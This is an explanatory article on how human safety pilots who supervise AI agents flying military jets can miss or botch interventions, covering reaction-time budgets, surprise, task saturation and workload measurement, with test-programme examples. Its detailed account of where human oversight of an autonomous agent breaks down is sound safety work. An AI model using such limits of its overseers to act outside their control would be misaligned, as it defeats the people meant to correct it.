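# Human performance degradation in safety pilots supervising autonomous flight

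## The safety pilot's job on an aircraft flown by AI

A safety pilot is a qualified pilot who rides in a test aircraft, monitors the system flying it, and can take control at any time. Since December 2022, the United States Air Force has used safety pilots to supervise AI agents that fly a crewed fighter for part of a sortie. These agents are software, often a trained neural network. This arrangement relies on the assumption that the safety pilot will notice when something goes wrong and be fit to correct it. Decades of research on pilots' attention, and on how hard manoeuvring affects their blood supply and sense of balance, give reasons to examine that assumption.

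The work is divided into test points, each a planned manoeuvre or condition flown to collect data. Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out* (2023) describes the routine on the Air Force's main AI testbed, a two-seat jet called the X-62A. A human pilot flies to the test area and brings the jet to the planned height and speed. The second crew member loads a simulation of the aircraft the X-62A will imitate that day, and the pilot engages it. The second crew member then selects an AI agent on a tablet and loads it into the autonomy computer. Pushing a button in the cockpit gives the agent control of the jet. The agent may follow a set pattern or fight a simulated enemy.

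Once the AI is flying, the pilot watches. When the test point ends, the pilot takes back control, sets up the next test point, and eventually flies home. If a test point goes badly, the pilot must intervene early, which means noticing the problem, deciding to act, taking control and recovering the aircraft.

### The aircraft and what they have flown

There is only one X-62A. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft* lists it as a highly modified F-16D that first flew in April 1992 as VISTA (Variable Stability In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft). Engineers can reprogram it to handle like another aeroplane, such as a cargo plane or a business jet. The Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California used it that way for two decades before anyone installed a neural network in it.

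The X-62A's best-known flights took place in 2023 under Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). AI agents flew the aircraft in dogfights against human-piloted F-16s, starting with defensive set-ups and working up to nose-to-nose engagements. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that figure is their closing speed, as it presumably is, two jets flying straight at each other would have crossed the gap in a little over a second. The safety pilots on board could disengage the AI but did not need to during the dogfights.

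The work since then has become more varied and more physically demanding for the people on board. In Have Remy, a project Lockheed Martin announced in February 2026, agents flew missile-evasion manoeuvres over more than 100 test points. Evading a missile requires high-g turns (The Aviationist, 2026), which the crew feel. HAVE HEAT followed in April 2026. An infrared sensor on the X-62A tracked a live T-38 jet, and an AI agent used the sensor data to steer into position for an intercept. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (The Aviationist, 2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights.

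Using a single aircraft limits how much testing can be done, so the Air Force has also converted a group of ordinary F-16s under a programme called VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-gen Operations Model). *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the first one flew two years after modification work began. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) dates the check flights at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida to June 2026 and the first AI-controlled flying to about a month later. The pilot flips a switch to change between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) calls this "human-on-the-loop" testing. In practice, the agent flies without needing permission while a human watches and can step in.

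Pilots of a Swedish Saab Gripen E fighter also handed control to Centaur, an AI agent from the company Helsing, between 28 May and 3 June 2025. Centaur flew engagements beyond visual range, where the opponents are too far apart to see each other, and cued the pilot when to fire (AIN, 2025). In the last of these flights, it flew against a real Gripen D. Nordic Defence Sector describes the human in the AI-controlled jet as a safety pilot, ready to take over if necessary.

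Saab also has its own agents and has flown them on the Gripen E for around two years, but disclosed this only in the autumn of 2026. Singsit (2026) reports in *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* that one of them controlled the aircraft autonomously in air-combat scenarios. Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, told journalists on 30 October that the agents were ready for operational deployment. AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) quotes him as putting the remaining wait at "months, or single digits of years".

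Safety pilots will have much more of this work to do. The organisers of an X-62A research symposium in August 2026 wanted three scenarios for fiscal years 2027 and 2028 and received more than 30 proposals, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026).

### Who is on board, and who can stop a test

The safety pilot in the X-62A sits in the back seat. Breaking Defense described this pilot as a highly skilled F-16 instructor with special training on the jet, and only three people were qualified at the time. The front seat is open to anyone who passes a flight physical, and usually holds an engineer running the simulation or someone overseeing the autonomy.

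The number of people on board who could rescue the aircraft varies from flight to flight. FlightGlobal mentions two safety pilots for the ACE dogfights. In May 2024, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the front seat with a safety pilot behind him. The U.S. Air Force's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* reports that neither touched the controls during the flight. A U.S. Air Force photograph from 29 April 2026 shows a squadron commander and a flight test engineer as the crew of another test mission. A second safety pilot provides a backup, but an engineer or a politician in the front seat may not, and the Gripen E has only one seat.

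The safety pilot can stop a test at any moment by shutting off all the simulation and autonomy systems, which leaves a jet with normal F-16 controls. Other protections surround that one. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, set them out while planning a hypothetical flight test, and they call the safety pilot the last line of safety. Ahead of the pilot stand:

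- safety trips, which switch off the system under test when the aircraft exceeds a set limit and return control to the safety pilot;
- run time assurance, software that watches the aircraft in flight and changes or replaces unsafe commands;
- a control room on the ground, with which the crew communicates about each phase of the test.

The X-62A's safety trips date from the 1990s and cover more than 200 limits. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and a safety pilot for ACE, told The Air Current that because of these trips every AI flight had counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying. Run time assurance is newer. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version flown on the X-62A in September 2024, though the commands it corrected came from a human pilot. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*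 reports that in April 2026 HAVE HOLIDAYS, a test programme run in parallel with HAVE HEAT, tried out "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users.

Some of these layers depend on the pilot more than is apparent from the list. A safety trip returns control to the pilot, who then has to fly the aircraft. A radio call to stop works only if someone on board hears it and responds. Even a pilot in good shape needs some time to get used to the handback. Gray calls it "disconcerting" because after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve.

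### Watching instead of flying

A pilot who is flying the aircraft chooses each manoeuvre, so they know what it is for and expect the g-force, the roll and the changed view before they arrive. A safety pilot has to work out from the jet's motion what the agent will do next. An odd-looking turn may be a fault or a good move that no human would have tried, and the safety pilot has to decide which it is while the turn is happening.

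Safety pilots have reason to expect surprises. The ACE agents learned to dogfight through billions of simulated runs, not from reports of human engagements, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The early simulations had no rule against overstressing the airframe; the team added one before live flying began. After the first flights in December 2022, the programme's manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

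The agents also change quickly. During Have Remy, engineers developed and tested updates within hours and sent them to the aircraft in the field. Fast updates help improve the software, but the agent that flies in the afternoon may behave slightly differently from the one the safety pilot learned to anticipate that morning.

For nearly all of a test point, the safety pilot should not intervene, and taking over too readily spoils the data the test is meant to collect. When intervention is necessary, the pilot has to switch immediately from watching to flying, at a speed and attitude set by the software. A pilot flying by hand continuously makes small corrections and feels the aircraft respond, whereas a supervising pilot goes for long stretches without doing either and may then have only a second or two to act.

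Safety pilots sometimes have duties besides watching. VENOM pilots monitor the agent and also make sure the flight meets its test objectives. The Gripen pilots also had to attend to Centaur's cue to fire. These extra duties compete for the attention pilots need for situation awareness, which is knowing what the aircraft and its surroundings are doing, what that means, and what will happen next. The last part is probably the hardest for a safety pilot, because what happens next depends on an agent whose reasons the pilot cannot see.

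### What a clean record is worth

The 2023 dogfights are good news about the agents, but there were too few flights to show that the whole arrangement works. Kohler's account of the dogfights gives 21 test flights in total, while Air & Space Forces Magazine gives 21 missions before the dogfights started. Suppose, for simplicity, that there were 21 flights and that each had the same independent chance of needing an intervention. Even if that chance were as high as 13%, there would be about a one-in-twenty probability of completing all 21 without any interventions.

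The team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software during the real flights, so the flights did not all test the same system. A safety trip may also return control to a pilot who never touches the switch, and Kohler does not report how many trips occurred.

The dogfights provide almost no data on the safety pilots' performance. The pilots never intervened, so there are no reaction times to measure and no late or botched recoveries to study. More uneventful flights would not provide this evidence. It has to come from other sources, mostly simulators, centrifuges and accident investigations, and mostly from pilots who were flying the aircraft themselves or monitoring much simpler automation.

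### Five ways to miss the moment

Five impairments matter most for a safety pilot. Task saturation occurs when the pilot has more to do than time allows, so some tasks are delayed or missed. Distraction draws attention away from monitoring to something else, such as a radio call, a tablet or a stray thought, and is more likely in a job that consists largely of waiting. In target fixation, the pilot focuses so closely on one object or task, such as the opposing aircraft, that other vital information goes unnoticed. G-induced loss of consciousness (G-LOC) occurs when hard manoeuvring drives blood away from the head and too little reaches the brain, leaving the pilot unable to press a switch. Spatial disorientation is a false sense of the aircraft's attitude, motion or position relative to the Earth. It can lead a safety pilot to take control from an agent that was flying correctly, or to take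 control at the right time but steer the wrong way.

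## How long a pilot has to intervene

Whether a safety pilot can rescue a failing test point depends on how long the intervention takes and how long the aircraft has before it crosses a safety limit. To intervene, the pilot has to detect a change, diagnose it, decide whether to act, take control from the agent and recover the aircraft. These five stages overlap in practice, since a pilot may grab the stick before knowing what went wrong, but separating them makes it easier to see how long each one takes.

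The time budget compares the total with the time available:

> detect + diagnose + decide + switch + recover < remaining margin ÷ rate at which the margin shrinks

Each term on the left is the time, in seconds, that stage takes. The margin is how much room the aircraft has left before the limit, such as feet of separation or height. If the left side is larger, the aircraft crosses the limit even if the pilot makes no mistakes.

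### A wingman closing on its leader

Suppose an agent flies a wingman 300 feet behind a crewed leader, and the test team has set a minimum separation of 100 feet. If the wingman closes the 200-foot margin at 10 feet per second, it reaches the limit in 20 seconds. At 50 feet per second, or about 30 knots, it takes 4 seconds.

Real test programmes have used similar set-ups. Hobbs and colleagues planned a flight test in which a neural network flies an aircraft to join up with a crewed lead aircraft. Have Raider, an earlier Test Pilot School project, tried the same task with conventional control software. Its aircraft carried an automatic system for avoiding mid-air collisions, but the system only recorded when it would have acted, so the safety pilot was the main protection against hitting the lead aircraft.

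The pilot cannot spend all 4 seconds noticing and deciding, because the wingman keeps closing after the pilot takes over. If throttling back and opening the speedbrakes reduces the closing speed by 10 feet per second every second, stopping a closure of 50 feet per second takes 5 seconds. The wingman averages 25 feet per second while it slows, so the recovery uses 125 feet. That leaves 75 feet, or 1.5 seconds at 50 feet per second, for the first four stages together. The inequality is too strict here because it treats the closing speed as constant, and so counts the 5-second recovery as exceeding the 4 seconds available.

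At a closing speed of 10 feet per second, the recovery uses only 5 feet of the margin, and the pilot has 19.5 seconds before it must begin. At 50 feet per second, the pilot has 1.5 seconds, a thirteenth as long. In general, the time left for the first four stages is M/v − v/2a, where M is the margin, v is the closing speed and a is the rate at which the pilot can reduce that speed.

The closing speed may also rise. If a fault opens the throttle and the wingman, initially closing at 10 feet per second, gains another 10 every second, it covers the 200 feet in 5.4 seconds instead of 20. Distance alone is therefore a poor guide to safety. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman that is still at the minimum safe separation but closing too fast to avoid a collision.

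### Which stages each impairment affects

| Impairment | Effect on the intervention |
|---|---|
| Task saturation | Lengthens detection, diagnosis and decision, because each has to wait for other tasks. The pilot may drop one altogether. |
| Distraction | Delays detection, or removes it if attention returns too late. Diagnosis also takes longer, because the pilot missed what came before. |
| Target fixation | Removes detection of anything outside the object of attention. Can delay the decision if the pilot wants to finish the task. |
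| G-LOC | Removes all five stages until the pilot wakes and works out what is happening. |
| Spatial disorientation | Can prevent detection or cause a false alarm. Leads to a wrong diagnosis, and can make the pilot recover in the wrong direction. |

Starting the wingman at 500 feet instead of 300 gives the pilot 4 more seconds to intervene at the faster closing speed. That would cover a moderate delay, but it would not help a pilot who stays unconscious throughout.

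### Measured response times

*Pilot Intervention Times in Helicopter Emergencies* (Chappelow and Smith, 1999) measured how long 16 civil pilots in a helicopter simulator took to move the controls after the automatic flight control system pushed the nose up or down without a command. This interval includes the time to detect the problem, diagnose it and decide what to do.

In the hover, the pilots took 0.4 seconds on average to respond, and 90% of them responded within 0.69 seconds. In cruise, they took 1.59 seconds on average, and 90% responded within 2.4 seconds. Chappelow and Smith attribute the difference to a hovering pilot already concentrating on the attitude that the failure disturbs. The true difference may be larger, because every pilot faced the hover failure first and so had some practice before the cruise failure.

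A safety pilot in close formation may watch the leader as intently as a hovering pilot watches the nose. But vigilance tends to fade after a long uneventful spell, so the cruise figures are then probably a better guide, and even they may be optimistic. The fast wingman leaves 1.5 seconds for the first four stages, so an average pilot with cruise-like attention would respond slightly too late. The helicopter pilots also had no agent to disengage and only had to move the stick.

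Chappelow and Smith also simulated total power failures, in which the pilot must quickly lower the collective, the lever that sets the pitch of the rotor blades. If the pilot did nothing, a Chinook became unrecoverable after 3.8 seconds. In each of the three helicopter types tested, one pilot in ten took more than about 4.4 seconds to finish lowering the lever. Pilots had very little time to spare, though some of those who took longer may still have saved the aircraft, since even a partly lowered lever helps.

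Averages can hide the slowest responses. In the Super Puma simulator, Chappelow and Smith used a minor electrical fault to distract pilots before some power failures. The average time to first movement rose only from 2.22 to 2.31 seconds, and they found no significant effect. But the 90th percentile rose from 2.95 to 4.82 seconds. This could be chance in a small sample, or the distraction may have delayed a few pilots considerably and had little effect on the rest.

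The detailed analysis also excluded a small number of responses because the pilot hesitated or first moved the control the wrong way, which made the timing unclear. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring a typical reaction, but they are the responses a safety planner most needs to know about.

Laboratory research suggests that a safety pilot's task is harder still. People react more slowly when an event is rare and when their attention is divided. Reaction time also rises by a roughly constant amount each time the number of possible events and responses doubles. Helicopter pilots train for a short list of urgent failures, each with recognisable cues, whereas an AI agent can go wrong in ways that nobody has listed.

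### Startle and surprise

Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expects and what happens. Startle is a physical and emotional reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang, and includes flinching and a racing heart. A pilot can experience either without the other.

*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) tested surprise by giving 20 airline pilots the same stall twice in a moving simulator. A stall happens when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the pilot has to push the nose down to recover. The pilots had just practised this recovery. In the test, a tailwind took 75 knots off the airspeed in five seconds while the simulator trimmed the nose up without the pilots' knowledge.

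In one condition, the experimenters told the pilots that a stall was coming and roughly when. In the other, they said a new part of the experiment, about sensory illusions, had begun. As the stall started, they asked the pilots to rate their sickness on a scale next to the throttle, which drew their eyes away from the instruments. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first and half had it second.

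The pilots first responded after an average of 2.02 seconds when they expected the stall and 4.12 seconds when they did not. Recovery then took about 22 seconds in both conditions. Sixteen of the 20 pilots correctly began by pushing the nose down when they expected the stall, but only six did so when surprised. Everyone recovered safely, but no pilot met more of the four scoring criteria when surprised than when expecting the stall. One pilot later described having a different "mental image" of the task, which "had to switch".

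Surprise alone may not account for the full two seconds. Landman and colleagues caution that looking at the sickness scale probably also affected the times. It may have affected the order of the control movements too, because the simulated aircraft dropped a wing if the stall continued, so a pilot who looked up late had more to correct at once. A safety pilot could easily face the same combination of surprise and distraction if a fault occurred during a glance at a tablet.

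The result fits an earlier experiment by Casner and colleagues, summarised in *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*. Eighteen pilots faced stalls, wind shear and engine failures, and they responded more slowly and less correctly when the event was a surprise.

Knowing that the agent may fail should help safety pilots, but probably less than preparation helped the pilots in Landman's experiment, who knew which failure was coming and could mentally rehearse the response. A safety pilot usually doesn't know which failure will occur or when, and has also learned that odd behaviour from the agent is often harmless.

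More recent evidence emphasizes startle. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, had 26 pilots fly eight simulated scenarios, including an engine failure, a lightning strike and a false stall warning. While flying, they heard a series of numbers and clicked a button once for odd and twice for even. Slower clicks meant the pilot had less spare attention.

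Pilots were 49 milliseconds slower at a side task for each extra point of startle they reported on a five-point scale. Surprise had no significant effect of its own. This does not contradict the 2017 result, because speed at a side task is different from the time a pilot takes to respond to the emergency itself. For the same reason, the 49 milliseconds does not estimate how much later a startled pilot would take control. Chen and colleagues suggest that their events may have been too easy to make sense of, and that the startle was probably weaker than in a real emergency.

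The study's most useful finding for safety pilots may be how long the slowdown lasted. The pilots soon returned to normal after the lightning strike and a display failure, which required no special control inputs. When they had to fly the aircraft out of trouble, as in the engine failure, they were slower for the whole 28 seconds measured. Part of this slowdown comes from the effort of flying, but a safety pilot who has just taken over probably still has little attention left for a radio call or a second fault. More experienced pilots slowed down less, which is encouraging given how experienced the X-62A's safety pilots are.

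### The delays regulators assume

Aviation regulators have long had to decide how quickly a pilot will catch a failing autopilot. They assume in the US rule for large aeroplanes, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 25.1329*, that the pilot begins corrective action "within a reasonable period of time". The helicopter rule in the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations, contains the same phrase, and neither passage gives a number.

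An older guidance document from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *AC 29 1*, covers automatic stabilisation equipment in helicopters. It allows a one-second delay in climbing flight and no delay in take-off, landing, hovering and manoeuvring, presumably because the pilot already has both hands on the controls in those phases. But the hovering pilots in Chappelow and Smith's simulator needed 0.4 seconds on average, and they were the fastest group in the study.

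The British guidance in force when Chappelow and Smith wrote assumed intervention delays of 0.8 to 3.9 seconds for automatic flight control failures, depending on the phase of flight. For an engine failure in cruise, manufacturers commonly used one second. Chappelow and Smith recommended allowing at least 2 and preferably 3 seconds before the first control movement, though about one pilot in ten would still be slower. They also complained that the regulations used terms such as "recognition time" without defining them by anything an observer could measure. One second counted from when the fault occurs gives the pilot much less time than one second counted from when the pilot recognises it.

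The assumed delay can determine whether a test looks safe on paper. The table applies several delays to the wingman closing at 50 feet per second, with the same recovery as before. The delay figures come from different tasks and exclude any time needed to disengage the agent, so they are only illustrative.

| Delay before the recovery starts | Seconds | Closest distance to the leader |
|---|---|---|
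| One-second allowance in the FAA guidance | 1.0 | 125 feet |
| Average in cruise, Chappelow and Smith | 1.59 | about 95 feet |
| Expected stall, Landman and colleagues | 2.02 | 74 feet |
| 90% mark in cruise, Chappelow and Smith | 2.4 | 55 feet |
| Surprise stall, Landman and colleagues | 4.12 | Wingman reaches the leader |

The wingman stays outside the 100-foot limit with a one-second delay but crosses it with every measured delay in the table. The longest delay leads to a collision unless the pilot turns away.

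Regulators and manufacturers know that these assumptions are shaky. The FAA (1999) cited accidents and incidents involving pilots and autopilots as a reason to re-examine its certification policy. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association, a trade group, reviewed the recommendations that followed the Boeing 737 MAX reports and listed pilot response time among twelve topics that need attention (GAMA, 2023).

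Some approved designs still rely heavily on the pilot responding promptly. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), an autopilot that is losing speed on approach may give an alert and disconnect, after which the pilot is expected to add thrust and fly back to the correct path. Airline crews have trained for this, but a safety trip on a test jet can require a similar response in the middle of a manoeuvre the pilot did not choose.

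### Taking over too early

A pilot can stay within the time budget by acting sooner. With a three-second allowance, the wingman can close at no more than 40 feet per second when it is 300 feet away. At that speed it covers 120 feet before the pilot responds and another 80 while slowing down. The test team could therefore tell the pilot to stop the test whenever the closing speed at that distance exceeds 40 feet per second. The pilot would then also not have to judge what the agent is about to do.

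The drawback of intervening is that an agent closing at 45 feet per second may be about to slow down by itself, and if the pilot stops the test, nobody finds out. Because most test points go well, even a careful pilot may stop more good ones than bad ones. Suppose one test point in a hundred would break the limit, and the pilot mistakes 5% of the good ones for bad. In a hundred test points, the pilot would intervene needlessly about five times and with good reason at most once. After several needless interventions, the pilot may come under pressure to wait longer, which is dangerous if the next test point would break the limit.

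Costello (2020), in *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, analysed test flights in which an autonomous resupply helicopter system, AACUS/TALOS, chose and landed in unprepared landing zones. The system's picture of one landing zone became clearer as the helicopter flew from 410 metres away to 116 metres. A safety pilot who took over at 410 metres because the picture looked wrong would not have learned whether the system would correct itself.

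Costello found that the system could complete the task under controlled conditions but failed in conditions its developers had not anticipated, where a human pilot would use judgement. In those conditions, a safety pilot is also least able to predict what the system will do next, and so to know how long to wait before intervening.

Intervening early can be dangerous as well as wasteful. Hobbs and colleagues' hazard analysis treats a command given too early as a possible cause of an accident, just like one given too late. In their planned test, a photography aircraft follows the formation, so a pilot who suddenly breaks away from the leader has to know where the photography aircraft is. A safety trip in that plan also switches off the collision-avoidance software along with the neural network. If the pilot's own switch does the same, a pilot who takes over while the software is steering away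 from the leader has to finish the manoeuvre by hand.

### Scoring interventions

Test pilots have standard scales for rating an aircraft's handling and their own workload, but they have lacked one for interventions. Robert Joslin, a former military and FAA test pilot now at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, proposed the Pilot Intervention Rating Scale in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025). He then presented it at a flight-test safety workshop (Joslin, 2026, *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale for Identifying and Categorizing Pilot Contributions*).

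The scale runs from 1 to 6 and rates what would have happened if the pilot had not stepped in. Scores of 1 and 2 mean inconvenience, 3 and 4 mean minor damage or injury, and 5 and 6 mean major damage, serious injury or death. Within each pair, the lower score means the pilot followed an existing procedure, and the higher one means the pilot improvised or adapted one. A flight test engineer or another crew member who is not flying can fill in the card during the flight, and the team discusses it afterwards.

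This helps a programme testing AI agents find where the agent most needs a human. A cluster of 6s would indicate serious failures that had no written procedure. Defense Acquisition Magazine also recommends checking whether each intervention was appropriate, since an unwarranted one can reduce safety margins. Otherwise, a pilot who took over needlessly near another aircraft could appear to have prevented a disaster.

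The scale has had only limited testing so far. Joslin searched a US database of voluntary safety reports and found that 35 of the 139 results described a pilot stepping in for automation. According to the abstract of *Application of a Pilot Intervention Rating Scale to Aviation Safety Reporting System*, most of these received emergency-level scores, but in the workshop talk Joslin described "kind of an even split" between emergency and normal interventions. Nobody had verified the pilots' accounts, and none concerned AI. Joslin had no access to flight-test reports, many of which are proprietary.

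The scale also does not measure how quickly the pilot intervenes. Under Joslin's scoring rules, any intervention to avoid a collision counts as an emergency. A safety pilot who stops the wingman at 280 feet and one who stops it at 105 feet could therefore receive the same score, although the second was almost too late. The card covers only interventions that took place, so a pilot's failure to intervene when needed receives no score. To learn how well safety pilots keep within the time budget, a test team would also need to record when the margin began to shrink, when the pilot first moved the controls and how close the aircraft came to the limit.

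## Task saturation

*Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit* (Hamann, Kneffel and colleagues, 2026) defines workload roughly as the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up, and adds that performance declines once demands exceed the remaining capacity. A pilot past that point is saturated. Mansikka (2016) argues that a proficient pilot should perform acceptably and still have spare capacity for unexpected demands. Safety pilots are on board mainly to provide this spare capacity.

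The psychologist Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory divides mental capacity by sense (sight or hearing), type of information (spatial or verbal), stage (taking information in or acting on it) and response (hand or voice). Two tasks interfere most when they need the same resources. A safety pilot can listen to the control room while watching another jet, because listening uses hearing and verbal processing while watching uses sight and spatial processing. Reading a tablet while watching the jet is much harder, because the pilot can look at only one of them at a time. Using separate resources reduces interference but doesn't eliminate it, so a difficult radio call can still take attention away from the view outside.

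### How the demands add up

During a test point, the safety pilot keeps track of the aircraft's state (height, speed, attitude and g), any other aircraft, the boundary of the test range, the status of the autonomy, the radio and the test limits. None of these is difficult alone. Suppose each needs a look, or a moment of listening, of fixed length at regular intervals. The total demand on the pilot's attention is then:

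> demand = sum over all tasks of (length of each look ÷ time between looks)

The figures below are invented, but they show how quickly the total can grow when another aircraft passes close by.

| Task | Length of each look | Quiet stretch | Close pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft | 1 second | every 5 seconds (20%) | every 2 seconds (50%) |
| Aircraft state | 0.5 seconds | every 5 seconds (10%) | every 2 seconds (25%) |
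| Test limits | 0.5 seconds | every 5 seconds (10%) | every 2 seconds (25%) |
| Autonomy status | 0.5 seconds | every 10 seconds (5%) | every 5 seconds (10%) |
| Radio | 1 second | every 20 seconds (5%) | every 10 seconds (10%) |
| Range boundary | 1 second | every 20 seconds (5%) | every 20 seconds (5%) |
| **Total** | | **55%** | **125%** |

In the close pass, the pilot's tasks require 1.25 seconds of attention every second, so a fifth of the looks come late or never happen. Even if listening to the radio took no attention from the other tasks, the total would still be 1.15 seconds.

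*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar list from about 200 hours of tests on a two-seat light aeroplane that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. During an automated take-off, the crew monitored speed, position on the runway, the engine, the runway remaining, the radio and possible obstructions. Two test pilots and three engineers who later reviewed the recordings recalled low workload while taxiing and higher workload at take-off, when the pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch.

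### What a saturated pilot does

A saturated pilot drops and delays tasks, looks at fewer things, and may stop hearing the radio. At the extreme, this narrowing of attention becomes target fixation.

Task saturation usually degrades some tasks more than others. Hamann and colleagues had 14 airline pilots correct an Airbus simulator's altitude while setting headings they heard over the radio. In the easiest version, the pilots set the heading they had just heard, and in the hardest, they set the one from three commands earlier. Heading accuracy was 27 percentage points lower in the hardest version, but the pilots reacted to altitude changes about as quickly in both. They seem to have protected the altitude task at the expense of the headings. Someone watching only the altitude would have had little reason to think the pilots were struggling.

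Radio work suffered in a US Army experiment too. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) had 24 Army aviators handle four tasks at once on a desktop simulation, while software sometimes took over some of them (*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*). The average score for tracking a target with a joystick stayed between 79% and 80% in all four versions of the experiment, while the score for retuning radios on command ranged from 41% to 77%. Some of that spread is probably due to how often the software did the radio task. Still, a busy pilot may well miss a radio call to stop a test.

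### The M2-F2 crash

NASA's M2-F2 was a lifting body, a wingless research aircraft that got its lift from the shape of its fuselage. On 10 May 1967, a B-52 released it high above Edwards for its 16th glide flight, with Bruce Peterson as pilot. *Breaking the mishap chain* (Merlin, Bendrick and Holland, 2012) uses the accident board's report to reconstruct what happened next.

In the final turn, below 7,000 feet, the aircraft began rolling from side to side at more than 220 degrees per second. Peterson regained control, but the aircraft now pointed away from the marked runway and towards bare lakebed, where he had almost nothing to judge his height by. He had 14 seconds until touchdown, and a rescue helicopter he had not expected was ahead of him.

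In that time Peterson had to work out where he was heading, avoid the helicopter, judge his height, fire the landing rockets, raise the nose to slow the descent and lower the landing gear. He made three radio calls about the helicopter, which he missed by several hundred feet. When the pilot of a chase plane reminded him about the gear, his reply included "That chopper's going to get me". The gear needed less than two seconds to extend, but he lowered it too late, and the M2-F2 hit the ground at about 250 miles per hour before the gear was fully down. The aircraft rolled over six times, according to NASA's *Aftermath of M2-F2 Accident*. Peterson survived with serious injuries and later lost the sight of one eye to an infection.

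Peterson's account fits multiple resource theory well. He told investigators that he had decided not to move his hand until he had lit the landing rocket, and only then reached for the gear handle. Both tasks apparently needed the same hand, so he could not do them at once. He also could not remember using the rudder during the rolling, although he had, and it made the motion worse. He knew to avoid the rudder in those conditions, but pilots use it to coordinate a roll almost instinctively.

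Merlin and colleagues blame the final failure on task saturation, but other impairments contributed and are hard to separate. The accident board called Peterson's concern about the helicopter one of the major causes. A NASA doctor thought the rolling could have disoriented him for 10 seconds, which would have left him about 4 seconds for everything else.

Planning decisions also added to the M2-F2 pilot's workload. On earlier flights the helicopter had hovered at about 1,000 feet, but this time the planners let it wait on the lakebed and take off to a low hover after the M2-F2's release. The board suggested an approach that would give the pilot more time and height before landing. NASA also had the M2-F2 rebuilt with a third fin to make it more stable, and it flew another 27 times. These changes reduced what the pilot had to do in the last few seconds, which was probably more effective than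 asking an experienced test pilot to try harder.

### When the supervisor takes over

Peterson had been flying since his release from the B-52, but a safety pilot may first take the controls in a situation like the one Peterson faced when his aircraft stopped rolling, with an unfamiliar heading, another aircraft ahead and several tasks already overdue.

Before takeover, the work may have been easy for minutes at a time, because the agent was steering and the pilot only had to check on it. At takeover, the pilot has to fly by hand, find out what the throttle and controls are doing, diagnose the fault and tell the control room, while still keeping track of the range boundary and other aircraft. A long quiet period can also make this sudden increase in workload harder to handle. Hamann and colleagues note that work that is too easy can lead people to disengage, react more slowly and make more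 errors.

Preparing a simple response in advance helps safety pilots avoid task saturation. In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026), Air Force test pilot Greg Search describes supervising an agent on an uncrewed jet. When the agent made an inappropriate turn, he commanded a heading the team had already planned, so he did not have to invent a recovery while working out what had gone wrong.

Who decides when to transfer control may also matter. In half of the runs in the Army experiment, the software suggested handing over a task and the aviator decided. In the other half, the software switched the task automatically. When Vogl and colleagues paused the simulation to test how well the aviators understood the situation, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 averaged 0.85 and 0.82 in the two versions where the aviators decided, and 0.70 and 0.57 in the two where the switch was automatic. The gap may be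 somewhat inflated, because at least one question was about which tasks the software had been handling, and that is easier for aviators to remember when they have made the switch themselves. But a safety trip is also a handover the pilot did not choose, and it returns control of the whole aircraft at once.

Vogl and colleagues also concluded that a panel explaining the software's decisions increased workload. But under the study's own scoring, their averages for pupil size and multitasking efficiency indicate lower workload with the panel. I would still expect an extra panel to add some workload, but this result is weak grounds for removing information from a safety pilot's display.

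### Measuring workload

The most familiar measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration, usually on 100-point scales, and researchers combine the ratings into one score. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) points out that people give these ratings only after finishing the task.

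The Bedford scale is a quicker way to rate workload. The pilot answers a few yes-or-no questions about whether the workload was tolerable and how much spare capacity remained, which lead to a score from 1 (insignificant workload) to 10 (tasks abandoned). The steps between scores are not equal, so a 6 does not mean twice the workload of a 3.

A single workload score given after a test point can hide a short peak. Suppose workload during a three-minute test point is 20 out of 100 for 170 seconds and 95 during a 10-second takeover. The average over time is 24. Pilots don't calculate an exact average when they rate workload, and a frightening takeover may dominate the rating, but the score still does not show when the pilot ran out of capacity. In the Army experiment, average NASA-TLX scores varied only between 60 and 62, even though the radio scores varied widely.

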